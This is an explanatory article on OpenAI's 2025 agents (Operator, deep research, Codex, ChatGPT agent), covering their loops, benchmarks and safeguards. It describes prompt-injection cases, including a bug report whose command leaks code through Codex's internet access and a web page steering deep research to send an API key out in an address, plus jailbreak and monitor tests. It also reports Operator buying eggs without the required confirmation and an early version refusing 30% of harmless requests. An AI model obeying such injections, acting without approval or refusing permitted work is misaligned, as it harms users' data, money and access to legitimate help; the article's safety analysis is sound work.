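# OpenAI's agents from Operator to ChatGPT agent

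## OpenAI's 2025 agents and the ideas needed to follow them

In 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released four products that it called agents. Operator, released in January, used a web browser. Deep research, released in February, wrote reports from what it read online. Codex, released in May, wrote and tested code. In July, ChatGPT agent combined Operator and deep research into one system inside ChatGPT.

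Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently" when he launched Operator on 23 January, according to the transcript in GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025). The user gives them a task, and they do it. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Operator* (2025), uses almost the same wording.

This is a loose definition. The programmer Simon Willison quoted it that day in *Introducing Operator* and called "agent" a "notoriously vague term". "Independently" does not specify how many steps a system must take alone, or whether it must be able to do more than read. OpenAI called both Operator and deep research agents, though only Operator could place an order. A definition that fits all four products is an AI system that carries out many steps of a task by itself, using tools, until it finishes or needs help. The tools are other programs,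 such as a web browser or a command line.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot takes a message and returns a reply. Someone who asks it for a restaurant table at 7 pm may get good advice on how to book one, but still has to make the booking. An agent works in a loop. It takes in the current state of the screen or file, works out a next step, carries it out and looks again. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), a technical account of the model behind Operator, divides this loop into perception, reasoning and action.

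In the launch demonstration, a presenter asked Operator to book a table for two that evening at Beretta, a San Francisco restaurant, through the booking site OpenTable. Operator opened a browser on a remote computer, went to the site and searched for the restaurant. OpenTable had placed the user in Virginia, so Operator changed the location to San Francisco, where a note saved by the presenter said he lived. There was no table at 7, so Operator stopped to ask whether 7:45 would do, and he said yes. It prepared the reservation and asked again before completing it, but by then the table was gone, so it looked for other times. Skift's *ChatGPT Can Now Book Restaurants and Events on Its Own* reports that all this took less than a minute.

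A fixed script would probably have failed at the wrong city or the missing table. The loop worked because the agent looked at the page again at the start of each step. This also makes an agent harder to predict than a script, because each step depends on what the earlier ones found, and an early misreading can persist to the end.

The other products run the same loop on different material. Deep research reads a page and uses what it found to choose its next search. Codex edits a file, runs the project's tests, reads the output and edits again.

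### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Each agent uses a language model, a program that learned to produce text from large amounts of it. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in a long internal chain of text before it answers or acts. OpenAI's first was o1, and o3 and o4-mini followed on 16 April 2025. In the system card for those two, OpenAI (2025) wrote that they use tools in the middle of the chain, for example by searching the web or running a short program before they continue. An agent chooses what to do at every turn of its loop, and it can use the written reasoning to check whether the last step worked.

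Much of this relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks, a scoring procedure marks the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In supervised learning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. OpenAI used both for Operator. According to its *Operator System Card* (2025), supervised learning taught the model to read a screen and click accurately, while reinforcement learning taught it to correct errors and adapt to the unexpected. Deep research trained on hard browsing tasks and learned to backtrack when a line of search failed, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Coding suits reinforcement learning especially well because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests.

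Operator first ran on GPT-4o, which handles images as well as text but is not a reasoning model. OpenAI added the reasoning through reinforcement learning. Deep research already ran on an early version of o3. On 23 May OpenAI (2025) announced that Operator was also moving to o3, although the version for outside developers stayed on GPT-4o. Codex also ran on a version of o3, and ChatGPT agent later used a model from the same family, so much of the difference between the products lies in their specialised training, tools and permissions.

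### Sandboxes, prompt injection and system cards

A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Codex launched with a strict sandbox. OpenAI (2025) explained in a safety addendum that each task ran in its own container, a walled-off space on a cloud server, which held the user's code and the software needed to run it but had no internet connection. Operator's remote browser also kept the agent off the user's own machine, but it could reach live websites, including ones where the user had logged in, so the agent's mistakes could affect real accounts.

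Prompt injection means planting instructions in a web page, email or file to make an agent act against its user's wishes. It can work because the model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as input and may mistake one for the other. In an example from the Operator system card, an email addressed to Operator told it to open the message immediately and complete a survey. Operator reported the email to its user and asked whether to go ahead, as OpenAI wanted.

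OpenAI reports its safety tests and safeguards for a release in a system card. Operator's card covers attacks by outside testers based in twenty countries, counts of the model's mistakes, and ratings under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Most of the figures are OpenAI's own measurements on test sets it compiled. OpenAI does not always publish the card when it launches the product. It launched deep research on 2 February and said the next day that a system card would come when it extended access to a cheaper subscription.

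OpenAI called both Operator and Codex a "research preview", meaning an early release that had acknowledged limitations and that OpenAI would change in response to feedback. Operator's preview was available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, who paid $200 a month.

### What came before

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released an agent that operates a computer by sight before OpenAI did. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced it as a public beta for developers on 22 October 2024. The model looked at a screen, moved a cursor, clicked and typed, and Anthropic warned that it was "at times cumbersome and error-prone". On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a whole computer, it completed 14.9% of tasks from screenshots alone and 22.0% when it could take more steps, compared with about 72% for people.

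Willison found OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces very similar, with a chat panel on the left and a view of the machine at work on the right, but he considered Operator "much more of a product". Anthropic's demonstration required users to set up a container on their own hardware, while OpenAI ran the browser for them and gave access through a website.

ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* reports that Google and Microsoft had also shown agents by the end of 2024. Altman had said that 2025 would be the year when "agents will work" and suggested that they might join the workforce that year.

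OpenAI has used the name Codex for a 2021 model and two 2025 products. The 2021 model turned plain English into code on request and powered the first GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The 2025 Codex takes on a task in an existing project and tests its own work. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) compares the two. Codex CLI, released in April 2025, runs on the user's own computer in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The Codex released in May runs in OpenAI's cloud.

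### The releases of 2025

| Date | Release | Model | First users | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Operator | Computer-Using Agent (CUA), built on GPT-4o | Pro subscribers in the US | Remote browser, through screenshots and a virtual mouse and keyboard |
| 2 February | Deep research | Early o3, adapted for browsing and data analysis | Pro subscribers (UK, Switzerland and European Economic Area from 5 February) | Web browsing, Python code, uploaded files |
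| 16 April | Codex CLI | Any OpenAI model, including o3 and o4-mini | Developers, as open-source software | Code and commands on the user's own computer |
| 16 May | Codex in the cloud | codex-1, a version of o3 | Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers | Code and commands in a sandbox without internet |
| 23 May | Operator moved to o3 | o3 Operator | Pro subscribers | Remote browser as before; no terminal |
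| 3 June | Internet access for Codex | codex-1 | Plus, Pro and Team subscribers | Web access, off unless the user enables it |
| 17 July | ChatGPT agent | New model in the o3 family | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | Visual browser, text browser, terminal, connectors |

Except with Operator, OpenAI took less time over the year to bring each new agent to Plus, its $20-a-month subscription. Deep research took a little over three weeks, and Codex took eighteen days, by the dates in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). ChatGPT agent began reaching Plus subscribers on launch day, in a rollout that lasted several days, and reached the Enterprise and Edu plans on 8 August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). OpenAI had planned in January to extend Operator to Plus, but in late May it was still for Pro subscribers only, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3*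 noted. Two months later OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent and announced that the separate site would close.

Codex CLI was open source, so anyone could read and alter the program around the model. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, described it as OpenAI's first significant open-source tool since 2019. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, compared it to Claude Code, Anthropic's earlier tool of the same kind.

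The 3 June change in the table let users connect Codex's sandbox to the internet, which it had previously been unable to reach. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, reproduced an attack from OpenAI's documentation. A user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the report contains a command that sends the project's latest changes to an outside server. If Codex runs the command to reproduce the bug, it leaks the code. Without a connection, the command can't send anything. OpenAI therefore left access off by default and let users restrict it to a list of approved sites. Willison thought this sensible but pointed out that any of the 71 sites on the ready-made list might offer a way to get data out.

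ChatGPT agent had the widest set of tools. Besides Operator's browser, it had a faster text-only browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors, which let the agent read a user's account in another service such as Gmail or Google Drive. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that one practical reason for the merger was that many requests typed into Operator were better suited to deep research. It also acknowledged that the wider set of tools and larger number of users raised the overall risk.

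### What an agent may touch, how long it works alone, and when it must ask

These three questions apply to every release, and the answers differed from the start. Operator could visit almost any website that OpenAI had not blocked. Deep research could read the open web and any files the user uploaded. Codex in the cloud could access only the code and software that its user had loaded, until the change in June. ChatGPT agent could read private email and calendars, if the user connected them, in the same session as it browsed pages written by strangers. That combination makes prompt injection serious, because a hidden instruction on one page could direct the agent to send out what it had read in the user's account.

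The longer an agent works alone, the more it can do before anyone checks. The restaurant booking took under a minute, and the agent asked several questions along the way. OpenAI said a deep research report would take 5 to 30 minutes and a Codex task 1 to 30, and in both cases the user could leave and come back to the result. ChatGPT Work, a later agent based on Codex technology, can work on a project for hours, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

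A confirmation is a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve its next action. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before steps with outside effects, such as submitting an order or sending an email. With Codex, the main check came at the end, when the user reviewed the finished code before adding it to the project. OpenAI's November 2026 rules for its newer personal agents, called dots, still require approval for purchases. According to OpenAI's release notes, *Notes de la versió* (2026), the user reviews the merchant, the items and the total, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan.

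Every confirmation makes an agent less independent, and independence is part of Altman's definition. Willison observed that Operator frequently asked users for approval, and he thought this caution was understandable in an early version. But users who have to answer every minute or so cannot really do something else, and if they approve requests without reading them, their approval is not a safeguard.

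## Operator: an agent that works a web browser by sight

The Computer-Using Agent (CUA), the model behind Operator, received pictures of a browser window and could act on a website only through mouse movements and keystrokes. This let Operator use sites designed for people, even if the companies running them had not prepared for it.

### The loop, step by step

When a user typed a request, Operator opened a browser on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on OpenAI's servers. A copy of Operator's settings in *OpenAI Operator System Prompt* lists Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, as the only program on that machine. Operator then repeated four steps:

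1. It took a screenshot and added it to the model's context, the text and images the model could draw on at that moment.
2. CUA wrote out its reasoning about what to do next. It considered earlier screenshots and actions as well as the latest picture.
3. CUA issued a command, such as a click, a scroll or some typing.
4. The virtual machine carried out the command, and Operator took a new screenshot.

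According to OpenAI, the loop ended when CUA decided that it had finished or needed the user. If it got stuck, it handed control of the browser back to the user.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained Operator's system prompt, the instructions OpenAI placed ahead of every conversation. Willison published parts of it in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, including the list of commands. CUA could move the pointer, click, double-click, drag, scroll, press keys and type text. The mouse commands required screen coordinates, so to press a search button, the model had to find it in the screenshot, work out its position in pixels and click there. If a pop-up had moved the button since the last screenshot, the click would miss, and CUA would have to detect this in the next one.

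### What working from pixels gains and costs

Programs usually communicate through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one service offers to other software. A booking program with access to a restaurant site's API can request a table for two at 7 pm and get back a list of free tables. But someone has to write code for each API, and many sites don't offer one. Almost every site has buttons, menus and text boxes, and CUA needed only those. OpenAI argued that this would let agents reach the "long tail" of digital tasks, the many small jobs that nobody has built a software link for. It was working with the City of Stockton in California, for example, to make it easier to enrol in city services.

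The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared Operator to a humanoid robot (InfoQ, 2025). An agent with a screen, mouse and keyboard can in principle use any software made for people, just as a robot with a human body can in principle use any tool made for human hands. The comparison also suggests a drawback, since a specialised machine usually does its one job faster and more accurately than a general-purpose one.

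CUA was least accurate with exact text. OpenAI found that when the model had to copy a long password-like string, it almost always retyped the characters it saw on the screen, even though it could have copied and pasted them, and it often got some wrong. In one test, OpenAI asked for the first 60 letters of a virus's published genetic sequence. CUA reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the right answer. In another, it created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had developed it from. OpenAI had adapted the wallet test to a desktop for Operator, and it attributed such failures to the model having to work through a screen and cursor. CUA also made mistakes when editing text in ordinary editors, then used up its remaining steps trying to fix them.

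It was much better at navigating websites. In the same tests, it registered with a cloud provider and started a rented machine in 60% of attempts, or 80% with more detailed instructions.

Working from pixels is slow because the model has to process a screenshot and reason before nearly every click. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that agents take about 30 steps on average to do OSWorld tasks that take a person about two minutes. Each extra step is also another chance for a small error to spoil the result. Real agents recover from some mistakes, but if an agent never could and got each step right 97% of the time, it would finish a 30-step task only about 40% of the time (0.97^30). At 99% per step, it would finish about 74% of the time.

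### Benchmark scores at launch

OpenAI published results on three benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that allow comparison between systems.

| Benchmark | What it tests | CUA | Best earlier agent using a screen, mouse and keyboard | Best earlier web-only agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Tasks on a whole computer, often across several programs | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | Tasks on offline imitations of shops, forums and site-management tools | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
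| WebVoyager | Tasks on live sites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes OSWorld as a set of 369 tasks on Ubuntu, Windows and macOS. It was the hardest of the three benchmarks for CUA, which succeeded about half as often as people did. CUA scored much higher on WebVoyager, at 87%, but OpenAI said most of those tasks are relatively simple and gave no human score for comparison.

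CUA scored well above earlier agents that worked through a screen. It beat agents specialised for the web by one point on WebArena and matched them on WebVoyager. That was still a good result for a general method, because the same model could also operate a desktop.

CUA got these scores while working with less caution than it used in Operator. In one OSWorld example that OpenAI published, CUA's instructions were that it had full authority to act without permission, that nobody would be watching and that it should not seek confirmation. They also included advice to copy and paste when it might make a typing error. Operator did stop to ask its users for confirmation, and they had to think of any such advice themselves.

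CUA also scored lower when the OSWorld team ran it again. The team had rebuilt the benchmark in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified, fixing more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to gentic.news, a site that tracks AI models. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists the version of CUA for outside developers at 26.0% with a limit of 15 steps, 31.3% with 50 and 30.5% with 100. OpenAI had reported that the model improved when it could take more steps, but here it did no better with 100 steps than with 50. The tasks had changed and the developers' version may have differed from the one OpenAI tested, so the lower scores do not prove that OpenAI's figure of 38.1% was wrong.

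### OpenAI's models on OSWorld in late 2026

OpenAI's newer models have passed the human score on the original kind of task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 completed 47.3% of OSWorld-Verified and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, completed 75.0%, compared with 72.4% for humans. gentic.news' *GPT-5.5* reports 78.7% for the next model. In August 2026, the highest single-model score on Yutori's list was 86.0%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

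XLANG Lab and its collaborators released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, arguing that the old tasks were too short to represent real work. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading receipts, finding the matching orders in email and bank records, and asking the user about an inconsistency. GPT-5.5 fully completed about 13% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original study, completed 20.6%.

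GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This is a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint an agent reaches, and tasks average 27 checkpoints. It measures something different from the human score on the first OSWorld, although the two numbers are close. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but finished only 20.6% of the tasks, so Astra probably finished well under 72.6% of them. OpenAI also used a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

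OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced further improvements in computer use in November 2026.

The typical mistakes have changed too. CUA misread text and had trouble with unfamiliar editors. XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that the 2026 models handled individual clicks and edits well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through a task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors.

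### Ten tries at each task

Alongside the benchmarks, OpenAI published a small set of trials from Operator itself. It gave CUA each request ten times and counted the successes.

| Request | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Create a grocery list of seven products in Todoist, a to-do app | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of popular American songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Find a map of bear habitats on Britannica, then compare three kinds of bear | 10 |
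| Find a deal on a particular watermelon soda at Target and check whether it is gluten free | 9 |
| Find a London concert hall, with exact hours and a hint to use the filters | 8 |
| Find the same hall with a vaguer request | 3 |
| Find a Seattle townhouse on Redfin that meets several conditions | 3 |
| Enter text in an online HTML editor and format it as instructed | 4 |

The shopping list required many actions, but nearly all of them repeated the same two steps, typing a product and adding it. The house search had more ways to fail, because an agent could go wrong by missing just one requirement. The townhouse needed at least three bedrooms and two bathrooms, an energy-efficient design and a price between $600,000 and $800,000, and the user wanted it to be close to 1,500 square feet. OpenAI gave no specific reason for the seven failures and said only that reliability varied between websites.

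The text-editing task combined two weaknesses. CUA had seen little of that editor in training, so it found the controls by trial and error. It was also imprecise at editing text, and the user wanted different formatting for each of several lines, including colour, bold, italics and alignment.

Both versions of the London request were for a hall that seated 150 people on 22 February 2025, for under £90 an hour, with parking and wheelchair access. When the user asked for the hall for "the entire day from 9 am", CUA succeeded three times in ten. It succeeded eight times in ten when the user gave the hours as 9 am to 12 am and told it to look for suitable options in the site's filters section.

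OpenAI changed both details together, so the trial can't show which one mattered more. Ten attempts is also a small sample. By a standard exact test, a gap this wide would appear by chance about 7% of the time even if the wording made no difference. But the result is plausible, and it implies that users had to know how the website worked to get reliable work from Operator. Someone who knows that can often do the search without help.

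### How the safeguards worked

OpenAI planned for three sources of harm. A user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a mistake, or a website might try to trick it.

OpenAI trained CUA to refuse harmful requests and blocked Operator from opening certain sites, including many gambling sites, adult entertainment sites, and sites selling drugs or guns. The system prompt also ruled out tasks involving alcohol, cigarettes and song lyrics. Willison guessed that lyrics were on the list because the music industry is quick to sue. Operator also declined some lawful tasks, such as making bank transactions, trading shares and deciding on job applications, because a mistake would do too much harm.

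Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI tested CUA on 100 requests resembling ordinary use. CUA made 13 errors that caused some trouble, eight of which a user could have undone within minutes. In the other five, which were worse, it sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from a large batch of emails, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food.

Confirmations were the main protection against such errors. The system prompt told Operator to ask "before the final step of any task with external side effects", such as purchases, deletions, appointments, messages and changes to data or accounts, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. A user ordering twenty groceries therefore had to approve one order instead of twenty additions. Items in a cart cost nothing and are easy to remove, so waiting until checkout to ask carried little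 risk.

The rule relies on the model recognising the final step. That is easy when a page has a button marked "Place order", but harder when a single click both chooses and buys an item, or when a form saves each change immediately. Asking was also a learned behaviour, so CUA could fail to do it, and in OpenAI's tests it sometimes did.

In takeover mode, the user controlled the remote browser directly. Operator asked the user to take over when a site required a password, payment details or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. While the user typed, Operator took no screenshots and did not collect what they entered. This protected the password, but once the user handed control back, Operator could act inside the account. Willison therefore advised starting a fresh session for each task. For purchases, he suggested waiting until Operator reached the checkout to enter payment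 details, then wiping the session straight afterwards. Operator's settings had a button that logged the user out of every site.

Operator used watch mode on sensitive sites, such as email and financial services. If the user stopped interacting or moved to another page, Operator paused and showed a warning, and the user could leave it paused or return to monitor it. Unlike a confirmation, this pause did not depend on CUA classifying a step as risky. Because the user had to keep watching, Operator saved them effort on these sites but little time.

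OpenAI trained CUA to ignore prompt injections from hostile websites and used the system prompt to restrict it to instructions the user gave in the conversation. A second model, the monitor, examined the screen as Operator worked and could pause the run if it detected something suspicious. The user then decided whether to continue. OpenAI could update the monitor within hours of learning about a new attack.

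The monitor sometimes paused tasks unnecessarily. It flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, or about one in 300. If these false alarms were random, a 30-screen task would have about a 10% chance of being paused by one. OpenAI accepted them because it had tuned the monitor to miss as few attacks as possible. Willison doubted that the defences would hold once more people began to attack Operator.

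### What early users found

A Bloomberg reporter found that Operator was slow and often got stuck. In her review, quoted by Futurism, she wrote that it needed a "lot of adult supervision" and moved around the internet like "someone who's had the web described to them in great detail". Yash Kumar, who worked on the product at OpenAI, told AARP that it could do many things but "also fails miserably at a lot of things".

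In the best-known failure, Geoffrey Fowler, technology columnist at the Washington Post, gave Operator his address and asked it to look for the lowest price on a dozen eggs with home delivery. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to compare prices. In under ten minutes, it had bought a dozen eggs and paid for delivery, at a total cost of $31, according to his review in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI systems.

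Fowler had asked for a search. Even if Operator misread this as a request to buy, the system prompt lists purchases among the actions that need approval. OpenAI told the Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter requirements for transactions and better detection of ambiguous requests. The case also shows the limits of takeover mode, since Fowler had to give Operator access to his accounts just to see prices. If he had held back his payment details until the checkout, as Willison recommended, the order would probably have stopped there.

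Operator also did well in one of Fowler's tests, keeping him from falling for confusing prices from Comcast, an American cable company. He thought an agent could be useful wherever a website tries to mislead visitors, for example by hiding privacy settings or filling search results with advertisements.

### The move to o3

Operator still worked from screenshots after it moved to o3 in May 2025. Although o3 could write code, OpenAI gave Operator no terminal or other place to run it.

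Compared with other o3 models, o3 Operator had extra safety training for computer use. Some of the examples taught it when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. OpenAI reused the datasets and techniques from the first Operator's training against risks such as prompt injection.

The o3 version of Operator improved most clearly at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The first version, which OpenAI had deliberately made cautious, refused 30% of harmless requests in one set of tests, while the o3 version refused 13%. The o3 version also refused every request in the tests of illicit activities and prohibited purchases, up from 97%. It asked for confirmation and resisted prompt injection more often, by two or three percentage points, and it asked before every financial transaction in OpenAI's test set. The monitor, which OpenAI described as the main defence against injection, stayed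 the same.

StrongREJECT tests whether a model resists jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its refusals. OpenAI reported a rise from 0.37 for the old Operator to 0.97 for the new one. In January, however, it had reported 0.66 for Operator and 0.37 for ordinary GPT-4o. OpenAI may have changed the scoring, since the two documents use different names for the measure, or it may have put GPT-4o's figure in the later table by mistake. The new version scored much higher in either case.

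A model needed more than better reasoning to use a computer well. On OSWorld-Verified, ordinary o3 completed 23.0% of tasks with a limit of 100 steps, while the older CUA, which had been trained specifically to use screens, completed 30.5%. When the company Simular ran o3 inside its own agent software, the system completed 56.0%. Those results do not include OpenAI's o3 Operator.

Timothy B. Lee (2025) recalled in *ChatGPT Agent* that he had criticized Operator in June, after the switch. Outside developers kept the older version, which OpenAI had released to them in March. OpenAI had warned them that it was not yet reliable outside a browser and recommended human oversight for such tasks. A successful prompt injection could also do more damage on a developer's own computer than in Operator's remote browser.

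## Deep research: an agent that reads and reports but does not act

Operator could spend a user's money by mistake, but deep research could not buy anything, log in to a website or send a message. So the main danger for its users was that its report would be wrong, until OpenAI let it read their email.

### From request to report

OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* divides a run in ChatGPT into three stages. First, ChatGPT uses a general-purpose model like GPT-4.1 to ask the user about anything unclear, such as preferences, goals or constraints. It then uses a model of the same kind to rewrite the question and answers as a longer, more detailed prompt. Finally, the deep research model starts work, without asking any questions of its own. Developers who call this model directly get only the last stage, so they have to write a complete prompt or add the earlier steps themselves.

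Unlike Operator, which asked its questions in the middle of a task, deep research asked them at the beginning, so someone who forgot to mention a budget might not notice until the report arrived, up to half an hour later.

The model has a short list of actions: it can search, open a page, look for text within a page, or run Python code. It uses code for questions that need arithmetic as well as reading, such as what percentage of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden. A sidebar in ChatGPT lists the steps and sources. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), users see a summary of the model's reasoning, written by a second model, o3-mini, and not the reasoning itself. The finished report links sentences or passages to their sources.

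### How it changes course during a search

OpenAI published several of these summaries with the launch post. In one, the model had to find the conference paper published in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2012 that did not mention plasmons (ripples of electrons in a metal) and name the nano-compound it studied.

The model first tried to guess the compound, searching the journal for nanoparticles and following a lead about carbon particles in food caramels. Then it found a paper on "plasmonic crystals" that the journal had labelled as conference proceedings. It had to exclude this paper, but the label led it to a better method, which was to find all the 2012 proceedings and eliminate the ones about plasmons.

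The agent had trouble opening the journal's pages and inferred that the site had probably blocked it, so it looked for saved copies and searched for exact phrases instead. It identified four papers, linked them to a spring 2012 materials science meeting, and looked for a list of the meeting's papers, including on the news page of one researcher's laboratory. That page also seemed inaccessible, so the agent went back to searching for likely topics such as graphene. OpenAI cut off the trace before the answer because the question comes from a benchmark.

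In another example, a researcher asked how glassy polymers absorb mixtures of gases. When one search for an equation brought up superconducting cables, the model tried different words. Later it had trouble getting the full text of a paper. It considered a university's copy but decided that this might not display properly, so it turned to a snippet in the search results that described the same theory. A reader of the finished report can't tell from a citation whether the model read the whole paper or a few lines of it.

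### Training and the value of more searching

OpenAI built new sets of browsing tasks to train the model. Some tasks had a known answer. Others were open-ended, and for these OpenAI wrote rubrics listing what a good response should contain. A separate reasoning model graded the responses against the known answers or rubrics. Through reinforcement learning on these tasks, the model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files, to use Python, and to combine information from many sites.

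Rubrics make it possible to train on reports, which have no single correct answer. But a grader using a rubric can reliably reward only what the rubric covers, so it may miss a false statement about something else.

OpenAI also tested how the amount of searching affected results on an internal set of expert-level tasks. The pass rate rose with the maximum number of tool calls (searches, page visits and runs of code), which supports the decision to let the agent work for many minutes. OpenAI's chart goes up to about 80 calls, but its pass-rate scale stops at 20%, so the model failed most of these tasks even with the highest limit.

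The time a task would take a person was a poor guide to whether the model could do it. OpenAI found that the pass rate was more closely related to the task's estimated economic value than to this time. The agent can easily read forty web pages, which would take a person a long time, but it may be unable to make a judgement that an expert makes quickly.

### Benchmark scores

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, with multiple-choice or short answers. *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025) reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, led the project after Elon Musk complained that an earlier test by Hendrycks was at undergraduate level. Deep research scored 26.6% and o1 scored 9.1%, which McKenna called a nearly threefold jump in performance.

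The comparison is uneven because deep research could browse the web and run Python, while o1 could do neither. o1 had to answer questions about obscure facts from memory, but deep research could look up the answers. Deep research also ran on a newer model. OpenAI noted the tools under its table but gave no score for the newer model without them, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from searching.

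A model that browses the web may also find the answers to the test used to evaluate it. OpenAI found that answers to GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require reasoning and web browsing, had leaked widely online, so it blocked several sites before testing deep research.

| GAIA questions | Best earlier system | Deep research, one attempt | Deep research, consensus of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
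| Level 1 (easiest) | 67.92% | 74.29% | 78.66% |
| Level 2 | 67.44% | 69.06% | 73.21% |
| Level 3 (hardest) | 42.31% | 47.6% | 58.03% |
| Average | 63.64% | 67.36% | 72.57% |

For the consensus score, OpenAI ran each question 64 times and used the most common answer. This helped most on the hardest questions, where the model apparently made many different mistakes but reached the right answer more consistently. ChatGPT users got one run per request, so the 67.36% score is closer to what they had. That score was less than four points above the earlier record. There is also no simple way to take the most common answer from 64 long reports.

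Deep research scored highest, at 42.9%, on *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), an independent test of finding information on the Chinese-language web. The second-highest score was o1's 29.1%, achieved without browsing, ahead of search products from Perplexity, xAI and several Chinese companies. Web access alone was clearly not enough to do well; a system also had to reason about what it found.

### Why it needed few permission prompts

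Deep research took almost none of the steps that Operator had to confirm with the user. When developers connect it to their own data, OpenAI requires them to turn approvals off, reasoning that searching and fetching documents are read-only actions and that human review adds less value.

But opening a web page also sends information to the site that hosts it, because the site receives the page's address, which can have extra text on the end. Suppose a user asks about some code and includes an API key, a secret string that lets a program use their account. An attacker could put instructions on a web page for the model to open an address on the attacker's site ending in that key, then find the key in the site's records. OpenAI therefore prevented deep research from constructing or visiting arbitrary addresses. Its Python tool had no internet connection, so the model couldn't get around the rule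 by writing a program.

Unlike Operator's confirmations, these limits did not depend on the model's judgement. The ban on arbitrary addresses was meant to work even if a prompt injection succeeded.

Deep research's reports could themselves cause harm. The agent could gather scattered facts about a private person, such as an address, relatives and past activities, into one document. One outside tester used it to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for private information, added a blocklist, and monitored for abuse.

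### Prompt injection tests

OpenAI tested five attacks, each in a text version and a version with images. The attacks were meant to make the model answer "hacked" or "access granted", put a random location in its answer, advertise a website, or do an irrelevant translation. OpenAI ran them on a version of the model without the new protections and on the version it released.

The attacks succeeded more often with images than with text. Across all five attacks, the image versions succeeded in 18 of 161 attempts on the unprotected model and 1 of 181 on the released one. The text versions succeeded in 30 of 986 attempts and 1 of 985, respectively. The image version of the attack that inserted a random location succeeded in 5 of 27 attempts (18.52%) on the unprotected model and 1 of 38 (2.63%) on the released one.

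The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance, but the result for any single image attack is uncertain. OpenAI tried the "hacked" attack with images 39 times on the released model, and it never worked. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

The tests also covered only one of the two kinds of harm from prompt injection that OpenAI's system card names. All five attacks tried to make the answer wrong, and none tried to steal data. To prevent data theft, OpenAI relied on restrictions such as the ban on arbitrary addresses. It expected some real attacks to be more advanced than the ones it tested.

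### Errors that a reader can and cannot see

OpenAI acknowledged at launch that deep research sometimes invented facts, had trouble telling authoritative information from rumours, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. The last problem is poor calibration. If a well-calibrated system is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them are right.

However, *BrowseComp-ZH* measured the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and deep research had a calibration error of only 9%, compared with 52% for o1 and 53% for Perplexity's research product. Each question in that test requires one answer and a confidence figure, whereas a report contains dozens of claims, usually without confidence figures. The model may therefore do well on the test and still present a weak claim as firmly as a strong one. OpenAI's own bias test also suggests that the model tended to answer when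 it lacked the information to do so. It answered 95% of the clear questions correctly but only 63% of the ambiguous ones, because it chose "unknown" too rarely.

Citations are supposed to let readers catch such mistakes. For that to work, the link has to open, and the page has to be reliable and support the claim.

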